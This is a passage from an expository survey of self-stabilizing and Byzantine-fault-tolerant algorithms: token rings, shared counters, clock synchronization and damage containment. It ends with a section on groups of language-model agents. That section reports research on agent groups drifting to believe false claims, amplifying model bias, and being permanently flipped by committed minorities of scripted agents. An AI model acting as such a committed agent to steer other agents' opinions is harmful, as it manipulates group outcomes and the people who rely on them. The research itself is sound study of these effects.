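Clockwise around the edge from the top left corner, the colour rises by one, modulo 3, in seven of the eight steps and falls by one in the last, for a net rise of six. The net rise is zero around any square of four correctly coloured cells and around any larger region without errors. Recolouring cells inside a loop cannot change the net rise along the loop, so it can only move the error until it meets another with a net rise of minus six. If the grid was valid before the faults, such an error exists, but it may be far away, and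 nothing near the first error shows in which direction.

Small identical machines that toss coins can make such repairs on networks of any shape. In *Self-Stabilizing Algorithms in the Uniform Port Model* (2026), Brinker, Emek and Louidor place a copy of one automaton, whose number of states does not depend on the size of the network, at each end of every link. Each automaton can read the state of its partner at the other end and which states occur among the automata at its own node, but not how many are in each state. To choose a leader at a node, all the automata that claim to be leader toss coins to decide whether to withdraw, and if none remain, all claim again. From any starting state, such automata find a matching or a colouring that cannot be extended, in a time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of nodes. The automata must all act in step.

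### What the guarantee leaves out

Self-stabilization assumes that faults change the machines' data but not their programs. If machine 2 in the four-machine ring stops permanently, machine 3 copies its last value and machine 0 changes to a different value. Machine 1 copies that value, and the privilege then stays at machine 2 forever. If machine 0 loses its special program and copies like the others, a central daemon can bring the ring to a state where all the values agree and no machine is privileged.

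Checking only for convergence can miss a program fault. Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, analyse a ring by Amos Israeli and Marc Jalfon in which each token moves left or right at random and tokens that meet merge. If one machine never passes a token on, the ring still ends up with exactly one token with probability 1, but that token is stuck at the broken machine and the others never get another turn. Checking that every machine keeps receiving the token reveals the fault. Faults that recur, or machines that stay faulty, need different algorithms.

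The definition also does not restrict the system's behaviour during recovery. Suppose all four machines in Dijkstra's ring hold the value 4 and a single fault changes machine 2's value to 1. Machines 0, 2 and 3 are now privileged. If the privilege controls access to a shared file, all three may write to it at once, and the ring's recovery will not repair any damage to the file.

The machines also cannot detect when recovery is complete. Machine 0 reads a 4 from machine 3 both before and after that fault, and has the same privilege in both cases. Storing a bit that records whether the ring is working correctly does not help. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) points out that the bit could be set in the starting state even if the ring is broken. An outside observer could use the bound of 18 moves to determine when the ring has recovered, but only if the observer knew when the last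 fault had happened.

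## Shared counters and clocks when some machines stay faulty

Dijkstra's token ring never recovers if one machine stops for good, but real systems often have to recover while some machines are still broken. The harshest model of a lasting fault is the Byzantine fault, in which a machine may do anything, including sending different messages to different machines in the same round. Research on tolerating temporary corruption and lasting faults at once has concentrated on keeping a shared counter.

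*Near-Optimal Self-Stabilising Counting and Firing Squads* (Lenzen and Rybicki, 2016) defines a counting task for n machines that can all send messages to one another. A common beat marks the rounds but does not number them. The machines start in arbitrary states, and up to t of them are Byzantine, though the others do not know which. After some recovery time, all the correct machines must show the same number and add 1 to it in every round, going back to 0 after C − 1. In an example with four machines, one of them faulty, and C = 3, the correct machines start at 1, 0 and 2, and from the fifth round on they all repeat the sequence 0, 1, 2. Large chips need such counters because their parts receive a clock signal without round numbers and have to take turns using shared wires.

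Arbitrary starting states and Byzantine machines are each easy to handle alone. If all the machines start with the same number, each can count on its own and ignore any Byzantine machines. If no machine stays faulty, they can all copy one leader's number and add 1, which repairs any starting state in one round. But a Byzantine leader can keep the machines from agreeing by sending 0 to one and 1 to another in every round.

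### Why fewer than a third may be faulty

The limit on faults comes from a simpler problem, consensus. Each machine starts with one bit, and all the correct machines must end with the same bit. If the correct machines all start with the same bit, they must end with that bit.

Three machines A, B and C cannot do this if one of them may be Byzantine. Suppose they had a program for it, and compare three cases.

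| Case | Correct machines and their bits | Byzantine machine | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B has 0, C has 0 | A, which acts as if it had 1 | C ends with 0 |
| 2 | A has 1, B has 1 | C, which acts as if it had 0 | A ends with 1 |
| 3 | C has 0, A has 1 | B, which acts towards C as if it had 0 and towards A as if it had 1 | A and C agree |

In case 3, C receives the same messages as in case 1, so it ends with 0. A receives the same messages as in case 2, so it ends with 1, and the two disagree. The faulty machine can work out what to send in every round by running copies of the correct machines' programs. The argument extends to any larger system in which a third or more of the machines may be faulty, because each of the three machines can stand for a third of the system.

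This limit also applies to a shared counter, because machines could use one to reach consensus. *Synchronous Counting and Computational Algorithm Design* (Dolev, Heljanko and colleagues, 2013) proves this for a counter that alternates between 0 and 1. The proof uses two snapshots of the counter working correctly, one with every machine at 0 and one with every machine at 1. Each machine loads its own state from the snapshot that matches its input bit, and they run the counter for its full recovery time, after which all the correct machines show the same bit. If their inputs were equal, the counter was working from the start, so the final bit depends only on that input and the number of rounds. Since deterministic consensus with t faulty machines takes at least t + 1 rounds in the worst case, a deterministic counter needs at least that long to recover.

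Digital signatures raise the limit on the share of faulty machines that consensus can tolerate from a third to a half, as Ghinea, Kuhn and colleagues (2026) note in *Local Distributed Computation under Crash Failures*. Signatures are harder to use in a self-stabilizing system, because a transient fault could expose the secret keys.

### Agreement needs a common start, and a common start needs agreement

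It is hard to repair a shared counter by consensus on its value, because consensus algorithms run for a fixed sequence of rounds and the machines must all begin together. After arbitrary corruption, one machine may be in round 2 while another is in round 7. The machines could use a working shared counter to begin together, but that is what they are trying to restore.

One solution uses random coin tosses. Dolev and colleagues give a rule in which each machine stores one bit and reads everyone's bits. With four machines, one of them Byzantine, a machine that reads at least three 0s sets its bit to 1, and one that reads at least three 1s sets its bit to 0. Otherwise it tosses a coin. Two correct machines never follow opposite instructions. If one reads three 0s, at least two of them come from correct machines, so the other reads at most two 1s. Once the three correct machines hold the same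 bit, they flip together in every later round. Reaching that state takes at most five rounds on average. However, the chance that the coin tosses produce agreement in a given round shrinks exponentially as the system grows, and for 31 machines with ten Byzantine the same calculation gives about a million rounds.

Danny Dolev and Ezra Hoch avoided the need for a common start by beginning a new vote in every round. If a vote takes 40 rounds, 40 votes are always in progress. Any corrupted votes end within 40 rounds, and all later votes start properly. But each machine must store and send the messages of all the votes in progress. *Efficient counting with optimal resilience* (2015) reports that this increases memory and message size by a factor proportional to the number of tolerated faults.

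### Breaking the circle by splitting the machines

The third method builds a large counter from smaller ones. Lenzen and Rybicki developed it for any consensus algorithm, and Lenzen and Loss (2026), in *Early-Stabilizing Counting*, replaced its parts with faster ones. A basic version of their algorithm works like this:

1. **Split.** Divide the machines into two halves, each of which runs its own counter by the same method. The halves split again until each group is a single machine, which can count without agreeing with anyone. If fewer than a third of all the machines are faulty, the same is true of at least one half.
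2. **Filter.** Each half sends its count to everyone. A machine accepts the count only if at least n − t machines report having received it from a majority of that half, and only if it has gone up by exactly 1 in each of the last X rounds, where X is a constant. Otherwise it records that the half has no valid count.
3. **Choose a leader.** The accepted counts serve as timetables. At fixed intervals, each names the next machine on a list as the leader of a short vote.
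4. **Vote.** The machines vote on the value that the main counter should show when the vote ends, and set their counters to the result.
5. **Count.** In every other round, each machine adds 1 to its counter.

The filter prevents any two correct machines from accepting different counts from a bad half at the same time. With 100 machines and t = 33, a machine needs 67 matching reports to accept a count. Any two groups of 67 share at least 34 members, so at least one shared member is correct and reported the same value to both machines. A bad half can still make some machines accept its count and others reject it.

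The vote takes three rounds. In the first, every machine sends its value to all. In the second, a machine sends its value again if it received that value at least n − t times in the first, counting its own message. A machine that again receives its value at least n − t times is certain of it. An uncertain machine takes any value that it received at least t + 1 times in the second round, and otherwise keeps its own. In the third round, the leader sends out its value, and the uncertain machines adopt it.

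In the next example, machines A, B and C are correct, D is Byzantine, and t = 1. A machine can send its value again if it receives three matching messages, and it can adopt a value if it receives two matching messages in the second round.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value at the start | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| First round: from A, B, C, D | 5, 5, 2, 5 | 5, 5, 2, 2 | 5, 5, 2, 2 |
| Sends its value again | yes | no | no |
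| Second round: from A, D | 5, 5 | 5, 2 | 5, 2 |
| Value after the second round | 5, uncertain | 5, uncertain | 2, uncertain |
| After leader B sends 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If D had been the leader, it could have sent A, B and C three different values and prevented agreement. But D cannot break an existing agreement. If A, B and C all start at 5, each receives at least three 5s in both rounds, becomes certain and ignores the leader.

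The algorithm avoids this circular dependency because recovery needs only one vote that all the correct machines start together under a correct leader. The good half's timetable eventually produces such a vote. After that, the counter no longer depends on the timing of the votes, because badly timed votes and faulty leaders cannot change a value that all the correct machines share.

Until then, votes called by the bad half can disrupt those called by the good half, so the two halves call votes at different intervals. By the formulas in Lenzen and Loss's proof, the intervals would be 16 and 20 rounds for a three-round vote, and the bad half can then spoil only about a quarter of the good half's votes. If f machines are actually faulty, at least half of any 2f consecutive leaders are correct, so a correct leader soon leads an undisturbed vote.

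### Recovery time that depends on the actual number of faults

Earlier deterministic counters needed more than t rounds to recover, where t is the number of faulty machines they were designed to tolerate, even when fewer were faulty. Lenzen and Loss call their algorithm early-stabilizing because it recovers in at most a constant times f + 1 rounds, where f is the number of machines that are actually faulty. The algorithm is given t but not f. With 1,000 machines, t is 333, and if only two of them are faulty, the bound on recovery time is proportional to 3 instead of 333.

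The basic version also takes time proportional to log n, since it has about log₂ n levels of halving. To avoid this, the full version alternates between halving the group and letting one designated machine propose the count to everyone. If the group has no faults, that machine's proposal succeeds in constant time and the lower levels don't matter.

The full version also sends fewer messages. Once the counter works, the machines report their values to the leader, which calls a full vote only if fewer than n − t values match. Averaged over n rounds, the correct machines together send on the order of n(f log C + log² n) bits per round, compared with at least n² for earlier algorithms.

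The constants are large, however. For a three-round vote, the proof's formulas give X = 103, so every level waits for 103 faultless rounds before it accepts a half's count. It therefore probably takes hundreds of machines to improve on a recovery time proportional to t, though the proof is not optimized for small constants.

### How fast is fast enough

Lenzen and Loss argue that quick recovery also determines whether a system survives transient faults that keep occurring. Suppose that each machine is corrupted with probability 9/n in every round and stays out of step until it has had a full recovery time. The probability that a given machine is hit at least once in n/3 rounds is

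1 − (1 − 9/n)^(n/3) ≈ 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 0.95.

An algorithm that needs n/3 rounds to recover would therefore have about 95% of its machines out of step at once. It tolerates fewer than a third, so the whole counter fails. It never recovers because new faults keep arriving at the same rate.

They then argue that an early-stabilizing counter survives at the same fault rate, 9/n. On a large enough system, they reason, a stretch without new faults long enough for every machine to recover would almost certainly occur within n/9 rounds, before a third of the machines had been hit. But at this rate, 63% of the machines are hit within n/9 rounds. At a rate of 3/n the share is 28% and the argument works, though only for enormous systems. A round without new faults then has a probability of about 5%, so ten in a row take about 10¹³ rounds to appear, and n would have to be around 10¹⁴.

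The first half of the calculation leads to a more useful general condition. Let p be the probability that a machine is corrupted in a given round and R the number of rounds it needs to recover. At any time, a share of about 1 − e^(−pR) of the machines is still recovering. This share has to stay below one third, which requires

pR < ln(3/2) ≈ 0.41.

**A machine's recovery time must therefore be less than about 40% of the average time between its faults.** If every machine is corrupted once in 1,000 rounds on average, recovery may take at most about 400 rounds. If a fifth of the machines are also permanently Byzantine, fewer of the others can be recovering at once, and the limit falls to about 180 rounds. These limits are based on averages, so a small system needs a wider margin to allow for chance variation.

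The condition also limits the size of the system. If recovery takes n/3 rounds and each machine faults once in 1,000 rounds, the counter fails once n exceeds about 1,200. Beyond that size, adding machines makes the counter less reliable, whereas a grid under Toom's rule keeps its bit longer as it grows. Early stabilization does not remove this limit, because at a fixed fault rate per machine, both the number of machines recovering at once and the guaranteed recovery time grow with n.

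### Approximate clocks are almost as slow

Machines need a common beat to count together, and they may have to generate it themselves. In pulse synchronization, each machine has its own clock, and the correct machines must produce regular pulses at roughly the same time. This is much easier than consensus if self-stabilization isn't required. Srikanth and Toueg showed in 1987 that machines starting from a clean state can do it in constant time, even if just under a third of them are Byzantine. So it seemed possible that approximately synchronized clocks could also recover quickly from arbitrary states.

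Rybicki (2026) shows in *Self-stabilising approximate clock synchronisation requires linear time* that if at most t machines fail and pulses may be up to σ rounds apart, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee recovery within ⌊t/2⌋ − 2σ rounds. For t = 100 and σ = 1, recovery takes at least 49 rounds in the worst case, while an exact counter needs at least 101 rounds.

The bound is strong because its assumptions favour the algorithm. All machines can communicate directly, their clocks run at exactly the same speed, and messages arrive within a known time. Faulty machines can only crash, meaning they stop for good and may deliver only some of their last messages. The bound also holds for Byzantine faults, since a Byzantine machine can imitate a crash. The proof requires each machine to have finitely many states and n to be greater than t + 2. It does not cover randomized algorithms, some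 of which recover in time that grows only as a power of log t.

The argument is simplest for clocks that must agree exactly. Suppose they always recover within t rounds. A machine's view is its starting state and everything it receives during these rounds, and two views are linked if they can occur in the same run. If at most one machine crashes per round, there are at most t crashes, so the clocks must agree by the end, and machines with linked views must show the same time. But a crashing machine's messages may reach any subset of the others, so two runs can differ by a single delivered message. A theorem by Maurice Herlihy, Sergio Rajsbaum and Mark Tuttle implies that chains of such small differences connect all the views. Machines must then show the same time whatever their view, so the clock can never advance.

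With approximate clocks, linked views may show slightly different times, and the differences could add up along a chain. On a dial with four positions, a closed chain of views might show 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 again. Rybicki excludes this by allowing two crashes per round, which is why the bound is about t/2. By the same theorem, the views then form a shape without holes, so the differences along any closed chain add up to zero. Every view can therefore have a whole number instead of a position on the dial. In a run without crashes, comparing successive stretches shows that this number grows or falls without limit, which is impossible because machines with finitely many states have only finitely many views.

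Rybicki reports that GPT-6 supplied the first version of the step that compares overlapping stretches of a run, and Claude Opus 5.5 helped check and simplify it.

A simple algorithm shows that the bound is nearly exact for crashes. Each machine sends its position on the dial to all the others. If the positions it receives are identical or adjacent, it moves forward by 1. Otherwise, it moves to the middle of them and then forward by 1. In a round with at most one crash, the machines receive at most two different sets of positions, which brings them close together. Further rounds halve any remaining distance. At least two machines have to crash in every round to prevent this, so no crashes are left after t/2 rounds. With four positions and an even t, the algorithm recovers within t/2 + 1 rounds, which is the fastest possible.

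### Strict stabilization: confining the damage

In all these algorithms, every machine can hear from every other. In a network where machines communicate only with their neighbours, a few Byzantine machines can surround a correct one and control everything it receives. Mikhail Nesterenko and Anish Arora therefore proposed a different guarantee, strict stabilization, which allows any number of Byzantine machines but confines their effects. *On Byzantine Containment Properties of the min+1 Protocol* (2010) defines it using a containment radius c. From any starting state, the system must reach a point after which every correct machine more than c links away from every Byzantine machine behaves correctly and never changes its output again.

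Repairing a five-colouring of a grid can meet this standard if machines act one at a time and a correct machine that clashes with a neighbour switches to a colour that none of its neighbours has. A Byzantine machine can force a neighbour to switch repeatedly by copying its colour. But the switch itself never creates a new conflict, so the disturbance goes no further and the containment radius is 1.

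For other tasks, no fixed radius contains the damage. *On Byzantine Containment Properties of the min+1 Protocol* proves this for building a tree of shortest paths to a root, even with a single Byzantine machine. In the usual method, the root stores distance 0 and every other machine stores 1 more than the smallest distance among its neighbours. Suppose a line of 101 machines has the root at one end and, at the other, a Byzantine machine that also reports 0. The machine 60 steps from the root then stores 40 instead of 60, and all the correct machines in the half farther from the root have wrong distances. On a longer line, the damage reaches further.

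A shared counter cannot have a fixed containment radius, because the correct count on one machine restricts the count on every other machine, however distant. *The Impact of Topology on Byzantine Containment in Stabilization* (2010) notes that if a task restricts machines r links apart in this way, its containment radius must be at least r. On a line, for example, one Byzantine machine in the middle can keep the two sides from ever learning each other's count.

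Researchers have relaxed the definition in two ways. *The Impact of Topology on Byzantine Containment in Stabilization* lets the damaged area depend on the network's shape and the positions of the Byzantine machines. On the line, for example, the damaged area is the half nearer to the false root. *Bounding the Impact of Unbounded Attacks in Stabilization* (2010) keeps a fixed radius but lets Byzantine machines disturb machines outside it a limited number of times, even if they misbehave forever.

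## Language models as cells: what groups of agents agree on

A language model agent keeps a state, such as an answer or a list of words, reads messages from other agents and replies with a new state. Unlike the cells and machines described so far, it does not follow a rule that somebody wrote down. When each agent reads messages from only a few others, the group resembles a noisy cellular automaton, with the model's reply in place of the transition function. The reply is random because the model draws its words from a probability distribution. A setting called the sampling temperature controls how random it is. Near zero, the model almost always gives its most probable reply, and higher temperatures make unlikely replies more common.

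Nobody can predict from a model's design how it will answer when three neighbours hold yes and one holds no, so researchers ask it many times and count the replies. A group's ability to hold on to a value depends most on how strongly its agents follow their neighbours and how strongly they favour one answer regardless of what their neighbours hold.

### One question on a square grid

In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) measured both on a square grid with joined edges. Every cell is a copy of the same model and holds the state yes or no. At each step, a program picks one agent at random and sends it the states of its four nearest neighbours with the question "What state would you like to have?" The one-word reply becomes the agent's new state. De Nobili tested three small open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi-4-mini and Mistral 7B, on grids of up to 35 by 35 agents,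 using about a billion replies.

Let P be the probability of a yes, and let k be the number of neighbours at yes minus the number at no, so k runs from −4 to 4. De Nobili fitted the replies with the formula

ln (P / (1 − P)) = 2(h + Jk).

J measures the influence of the neighbours, and h measures the model's built-in preference for yes. This is the Ising model with magnetic field h. The last column of the table follows from the formula.

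| Model and temperature | J | h | Chance of yes when all four neighbours hold no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, lowest temperature | 0.35 | 2.8 | 94% |
| Phi-4-mini, low temperature | about 0 | 2.7 | over 99% |
| Mistral 7B, temperature 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.2 | 1.3 | 73 to 86% |

An agent whose neighbors all hold "no" would reply "no" more often than "yes" only if 4J were greater than h. For Llama, J would have to be twice as large as it is. Such surroundings are rare when nearly every agent holds "yes", so the percentages depend on the fitted line being accurate for them. If it is, a grid that started with every agent at "no" would lose that value within about one update per agent.

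A higher temperature doesn't help, because it weakens the neighbours' influence, J, as well as the preference, h. Phi-4-mini's h falls almost to zero by a temperature of 0.3, but its J is near zero throughout, so its agents answer at random. Even without any preference, the Ising model on this grid keeps a bit only if J is above about 0.44, and none of the three models reached that value.

De Nobili also swapped the words yes and no in half of the runs. For Llama and Phi-4-mini, the majority then moved to the opposite state, so the preference was for a word, regardless of the neighbours. Measuring only the group's behaviour can hide this. In the Ising model, fluctuations of the overall majority peak at the critical temperature, and the peak grows as the grid's side length to the power 1.75. Phi-4-mini's peak grew with an exponent of 1.75 ± 0.13, although its agents practically ignored one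 another. De Nobili considers the match a coincidence caused by how suddenly the preference disappears as the temperature rises.

These numbers come from one prompt that was not designed to correct errors. It asks which state the agent would like, not which state the group started from or most neighbours hold. The neighbourhood is also symmetric, so even a perfect majority vote would lose the stored bit under slightly biased noise, which Toom's rule withstands. De Nobili reports that changing the prompt can drastically alter the balance between J and h. The study did not measure how often a model would misapply an explicit rule, such as taking the state that its northern and eastern neighbours share. That is the error rate to compare with the roughly 5% that Toom's rule tolerates.

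Neighbours have much more influence when they send reasons. In *Physics of Agents* (2026), El, Paeng and colleagues ran about 10,000 groups, most with 32 agents, on random networks and square grids. They tested four models, including Llama 3.1 8B. In each of eight rounds, the agents sent their neighbours a short message with their position and one argument for it. El and colleagues fitted a similar formula and found that the neighbours' influence was strong enough to produce agreement.

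On mathematics questions, wrong majorities switched to the correct answer more often than correct majorities switched to a wrong one, and agents with the correct answer had the strongest influence. A language model can sometimes judge an argument, whereas a cell in an automaton cannot judge whether a neighbour's 0 or 1 is correct. This advantage disappeared on political statements, which have no answer to check, and discussion often moved the groups toward the political right.

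### Agreeing on a word

The naming game is a standard model of how a group comes to agree on one arbitrary word out of many. In *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games*, De Nobili, Iyer and colleagues (2026) ran it with up to 150 agents, any two of which could meet. Each agent keeps a list of words. At each step a random speaker says a word from its list, and a language model answers yes or no for the listener. After a yes, both agents delete every other word from their lists. After a no, the listener adds the word to its list if it isn't already there.

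The model outputs yes with probability π when the word is on the listener's list and with probability φ when it isn't. In the classic game, a program checks the list, so π is 1 and φ is 0.

The group moves towards agreement if 3π − 2φ − 1 > 0. To see why, suppose that only words A and B are left, and some agents hold both. Call the number of agents with only A, minus the number with only B, the lead of A. Meetings between an A-only and a B-only agent favour neither word on average, and neither do meetings between two agents with both words. This leaves meetings between an A-only agent and one with both words:

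- If the A-only agent speaks, the listener says yes with probability π and drops B. The lead rises by 1.
- If the other agent speaks and says A, which it does half the time, the listener says yes with probability π and the speaker drops B. The lead again rises by 1.
- If the other agent says B, the listener says yes with probability φ. Both then hold only B, and the lead falls by 3. Otherwise the listener adds B to its list, and the lead falls by 1.

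Adding the average effects of the two speaking orders gives

π + π/2 − ½(3φ + 1 − φ) = ½(3π − 2φ − 1).

B gains the same amount in meetings with B-only agents. If the sum, 3π − 2φ − 1, is positive, the word with more exclusive holders gains more in total, so a small lead grows. At the lowest temperature, Phi-3 14B has roughly π = 0.75 and φ = 0, which makes the sum 1.25, so the group should agree.

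| Model | π, from temperature 0.05 to 2.0 | φ | 3π − 2φ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 to 0.55 | up to 0.5 early on at temperature 2.0, then falling | about −0.35 early on at temperature 2.0, later positive |
| Mistral 7B | about 1 throughout | at most 0.15, soon zero | about 2 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.75 to 0.30 | near zero | 1.25 to −0.1 |

Groups of Mistral agents agreed equally fast at every temperature. Groups of Llama agents took about four times as long at temperature 2.0 as near zero, because they more often adopted words they had not encountered before.

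De Nobili and colleagues state that all three models always reach consensus, but their runs contradict this. At a temperature of 0.05, Phi-3 agents still had more than 30 words each on average after 175,000 steps, or more than 2,000 meetings per agent, and had not agreed. Several of the measured consensus times are also only lower bounds, because at least one run had not finished. For Phi-3, the ordering condition wrongly predicts agreement at 0.05 and no agreement at 2.0, the two ends of the temperature range. De Nobili and colleagues attribute the error at 2.0 to the small size of the group, since the threshold is sharp only for very large groups. The error at 0.05 reflects a limit of the theory, which has only two words and cannot represent long lists. They also report that about seven distinct words remained in the group at 0.05, which cannot be right if the average list had over 30 words,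 unless the lists contained repeats.

The wording of the prompt is a further problem. The prompt lists the listener's words, followed by the question "Do we add w to the list?", where w is the new word. However, answering yes deletes the list, and answering no adds the word. An agent that took the question literally would sensibly say no to a word it already had, which the study counts as a missed agreement. Phi-3's low π may therefore partly reflect a correct reading of the question. De Nobili and colleagues acknowledge that other wordings could change the rates, but they tested only one.

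Once every list holds the same single word, neither answer can change any list, so the agreement is permanent. If agreement on any word counts as a legitimate state, this permanence is the closure that self-stabilization requires. Convergence is less certain, and the game's rules don't favour the word the group used before a disturbance.

In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler version of the game with much newer models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Each of the 24 agents remembers the last 20 labels it heard and, when it speaks, chooses one of three meaningless labels. The prompt does not mention agreement. When all the agents are copies of one model and start with empty memories, chance decides which label wins.

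Minegishi and colleagues then mixed three models of different strength from the same family, and filled each agent's memory with its own model's label. The labels have no meaning, so none is more correct than another, but the strongest model's label won most often in all seven families they tested. In groups split equally between two models, the stronger model's label won 67% of runs in the GPT-5 family and 81% in the Claude family. They propose that stronger models repeat the majority label in their memory more consistently, so a few differing labels affect them less.

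### Small biases that add up

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, replaced the yes or no with a credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that an agent gives to a claim. The classical theory assumes that each agent moves to a weighted average of its own credence and those it hears. No agent can then move outside the group's range of credences, and if the weights are suitably balanced, the group's average never changes.

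To test this, Dhayalkar gave eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, a credence of their own and a message with another agent's credence. The test covered seven values of each credence, four wordings of the message and 45 claims: 15 true, 15 common myths and 15 uncertain. Including controls without a message, there were 73,080 measurements. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the updated credences lay outside the range that averaging allows. When the two credences were at least 0.3 apart, 5% to 24% of updates moved away from the other agent's credence.

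Dhayalkar then turned the measurements into a fitted rule for each model and simulated groups of 10,000 agents with it. In each of 30 rounds, every agent read one random neighbour. The fitted rules of four models (Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 4B) mostly led groups to believe false claims, whatever the network. The explanation is that small biases accumulate. If each round raises the average credence by an amount b, then after T rounds it is

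m(T) = m(0) + Tb, up to a maximum of 1.

With b = 0.02, a group that starts at 0.3 reaches certainty after 35 rounds, and a more sceptical start only delays this.

The formula assumes that b stays constant as credence rises. To test this, the table compares each model's average drift per exchange on the 15 myths with what its groups did.

| Model | Average drift on false claims | Simulated groups | Final credence of 12 real agents |
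|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | +0.248 | believe | not given |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +0.096 | believe | not given |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.015 | mostly believe | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.025 | mostly believe | 0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.040 | reject | 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | −0.070 | reject | not given |
| Mistral 7B | −0.084 | reject | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.088 | reject | 0.14 |

Gemma 3 4B and Qwen2.5 7B drift slightly downwards on average, yet their groups end up believing the false claims. A constant bias cannot explain this, but a bias that varies with the current credence can. Suppose the drift were +0.04 at credences up to 0.65 and −0.12 at 0.80 and 0.95. Averaged over the seven starting values it would be slightly negative, but a group that started low would rise and then hover around 0.75. The outcome therefore depends on the credence at which the drift changes sign. The mismatch may also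 arise because the group experiments used only two of the 15 myths, that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon and that people use only 10% of their brains. The constant-bias argument works for the two smallest models, whose groups ended in the same place wherever they started.

The claim that the network doesn't matter holds only within this design. An agent that reads one neighbour at a time cannot take a vote, and all the rules that preserve a bit on a grid use votes or something equivalent. Dhayalkar varied the average starting credence but not how the credences were arranged, so the runs did not test whether a network can remove an island of wrong agents. The experiments show that rewiring cannot correct a bias that every agent shares. Among groups of 12 real agents, changing the network moved the final credence on false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by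 up to 0.82.

The wording of messages also affected final credence. In the simulations for Gemma 3 4B, final credence averaged 0.81 over all claims when agents stated their estimates, and 0.48 when they also claimed to be certain of them.

### How large a group can agree

Many experiments with language models give every agent the opinions of the whole group instead of a few neighbours' states. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, found that agents in this situation follow the majority according to a simple formula. If m is the share of agents with opinion A minus the share with opinion B, an agent chooses A with probability

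P = ½[1 + tanh(βm)],

where β is the strength of majority-following. Suppose 60% of the group hold A, so m is 0.2. With β = 2, an updating agent chooses A with probability 69%, and the majority grows. With β = 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the majority shrinks. The dividing line is β = 1. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia found that β tends to be smaller in larger groups, so each model has a critical group size above which the agents no longer agree. They tested the models available in 2024, among which the less capable ones had weaker majority-following.

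*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces this limit to how models read long lists. Agents always recognised a 75% to 25% majority, whatever the group's size, but they missed narrow majorities more often as groups grew. A program that counted the opinions would have no such limit, because a 52% majority is the same proportion in any group. This suggests that the limit wouldn't apply to a grid, where each agent reads the same few states however large the grid is.

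Agents that always respond to the whole group can also get in each other's way. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026) compares people and language models in a guessing game where players see feedback only on the group's combined result. Both did worse in larger groups, but the language models' performance often dropped more. Some human players, but no language model agents, kept the same guess for a whole game, which left fewer players to coordinate.

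A model's preference can compete with its tendency to follow the majority. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, add a preference h to the formula, changing βm to β(m + h), and fit it to nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. They find that a group can stay on the side its model does not favour if β is large enough and h small enough. By their equation, a group with β = 2 can do so if h is below about 0.27. With h = 0.2, it can settle with about 94% of the agents holding the opinion that the model favours less. About 60% of the opinion pairs for Google's Gemini and 30% for ChatGPT fell in the range where this can happen.

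Such a group stores a bit, at least for a long time, despite a bias that would make the Ising model on a grid lose it. Islands of the favoured state cannot grow when every agent reads all the others, because each agent responds to the overall share of each opinion, which a few changed opinions hardly move. But this memory is not local, and it depends on agents reading long lists correctly.

The same mechanism can preserve a bad value as well as a good one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) found in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* that interaction in a coordination game can amplify a model's bias, reverse it or create one that single agents don't show. Above a critical group size, the outcome is predictable from the starting state.

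### Committed minorities

A committed agent never changes its answer, whatever it reads. This is a mild form of Byzantine fault, because the agent sends everyone the same message. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) showed that groups of language model agents can develop shared conventions on their own. Minegishi and colleagues report that the same study also showed that a committed minority of scripted agents can overturn these conventions.

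De Marzo and colleagues tested whether the effect lasts by adding committed agents to a group of 50 ordinary ones, all running Gemma 3 27B, and later removing them. On one question about gender, 35 committed agents moved the group to the opposite opinion, and it stayed there after they left. On renewable energy, where the model's preference is much stronger, 225 committed agents changed the group's opinion, but the group returned to its original opinion once they left. The 35 agents made up 41% of the enlarged group of 85, although De Marzo and colleagues describe such attackers as few.

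In the first case, a temporary disturbance permanently changed the stored value. The group reached agreement again, so it recovered in the weaker of the two senses that Kutten distinguishes. It did not recover the original value, even though fewer than half of the agents were ever committed to the wrong one.

Dhayalkar found a different effect in the simulations with credences. Committed agents with a credence of 0.95, at up to 10% of the group, moved its final average by at most 0.15, but they prevented agreement. With the rule fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. In De Marzo's groups everyone sees the overall share, which can tip suddenly, while in Dhayalkar's groups each agent occasionally meets a committed one and then drifts back. The fraction needed to tip a group therefore depends partly on what the agents read.

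### Copies make the same mistakes

By Toom's theorem, a group of agents can tolerate a preference for one answer if the agents misapply a rule rarely and independently. But copies of one model are likely to make the same errors at the same time. If a model misunderstands one question in 20, and every copy misunderstands the same ones, then whenever one agent is wrong, all of them are. The theorem doesn't cover errors with a common cause, such as these or the power cut described earlier. Sampling noise may be independent from agent to agent, but voting cannot remove errors that come from the shared weights, just as it cannot correct a mistake in the program of the Gács–Reif array.

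Agreement between copies is also weak evidence that they are right. De Nobili concludes that when h is much larger than J, an observer learns no more from many agents agreeing than from asking one agent many times.

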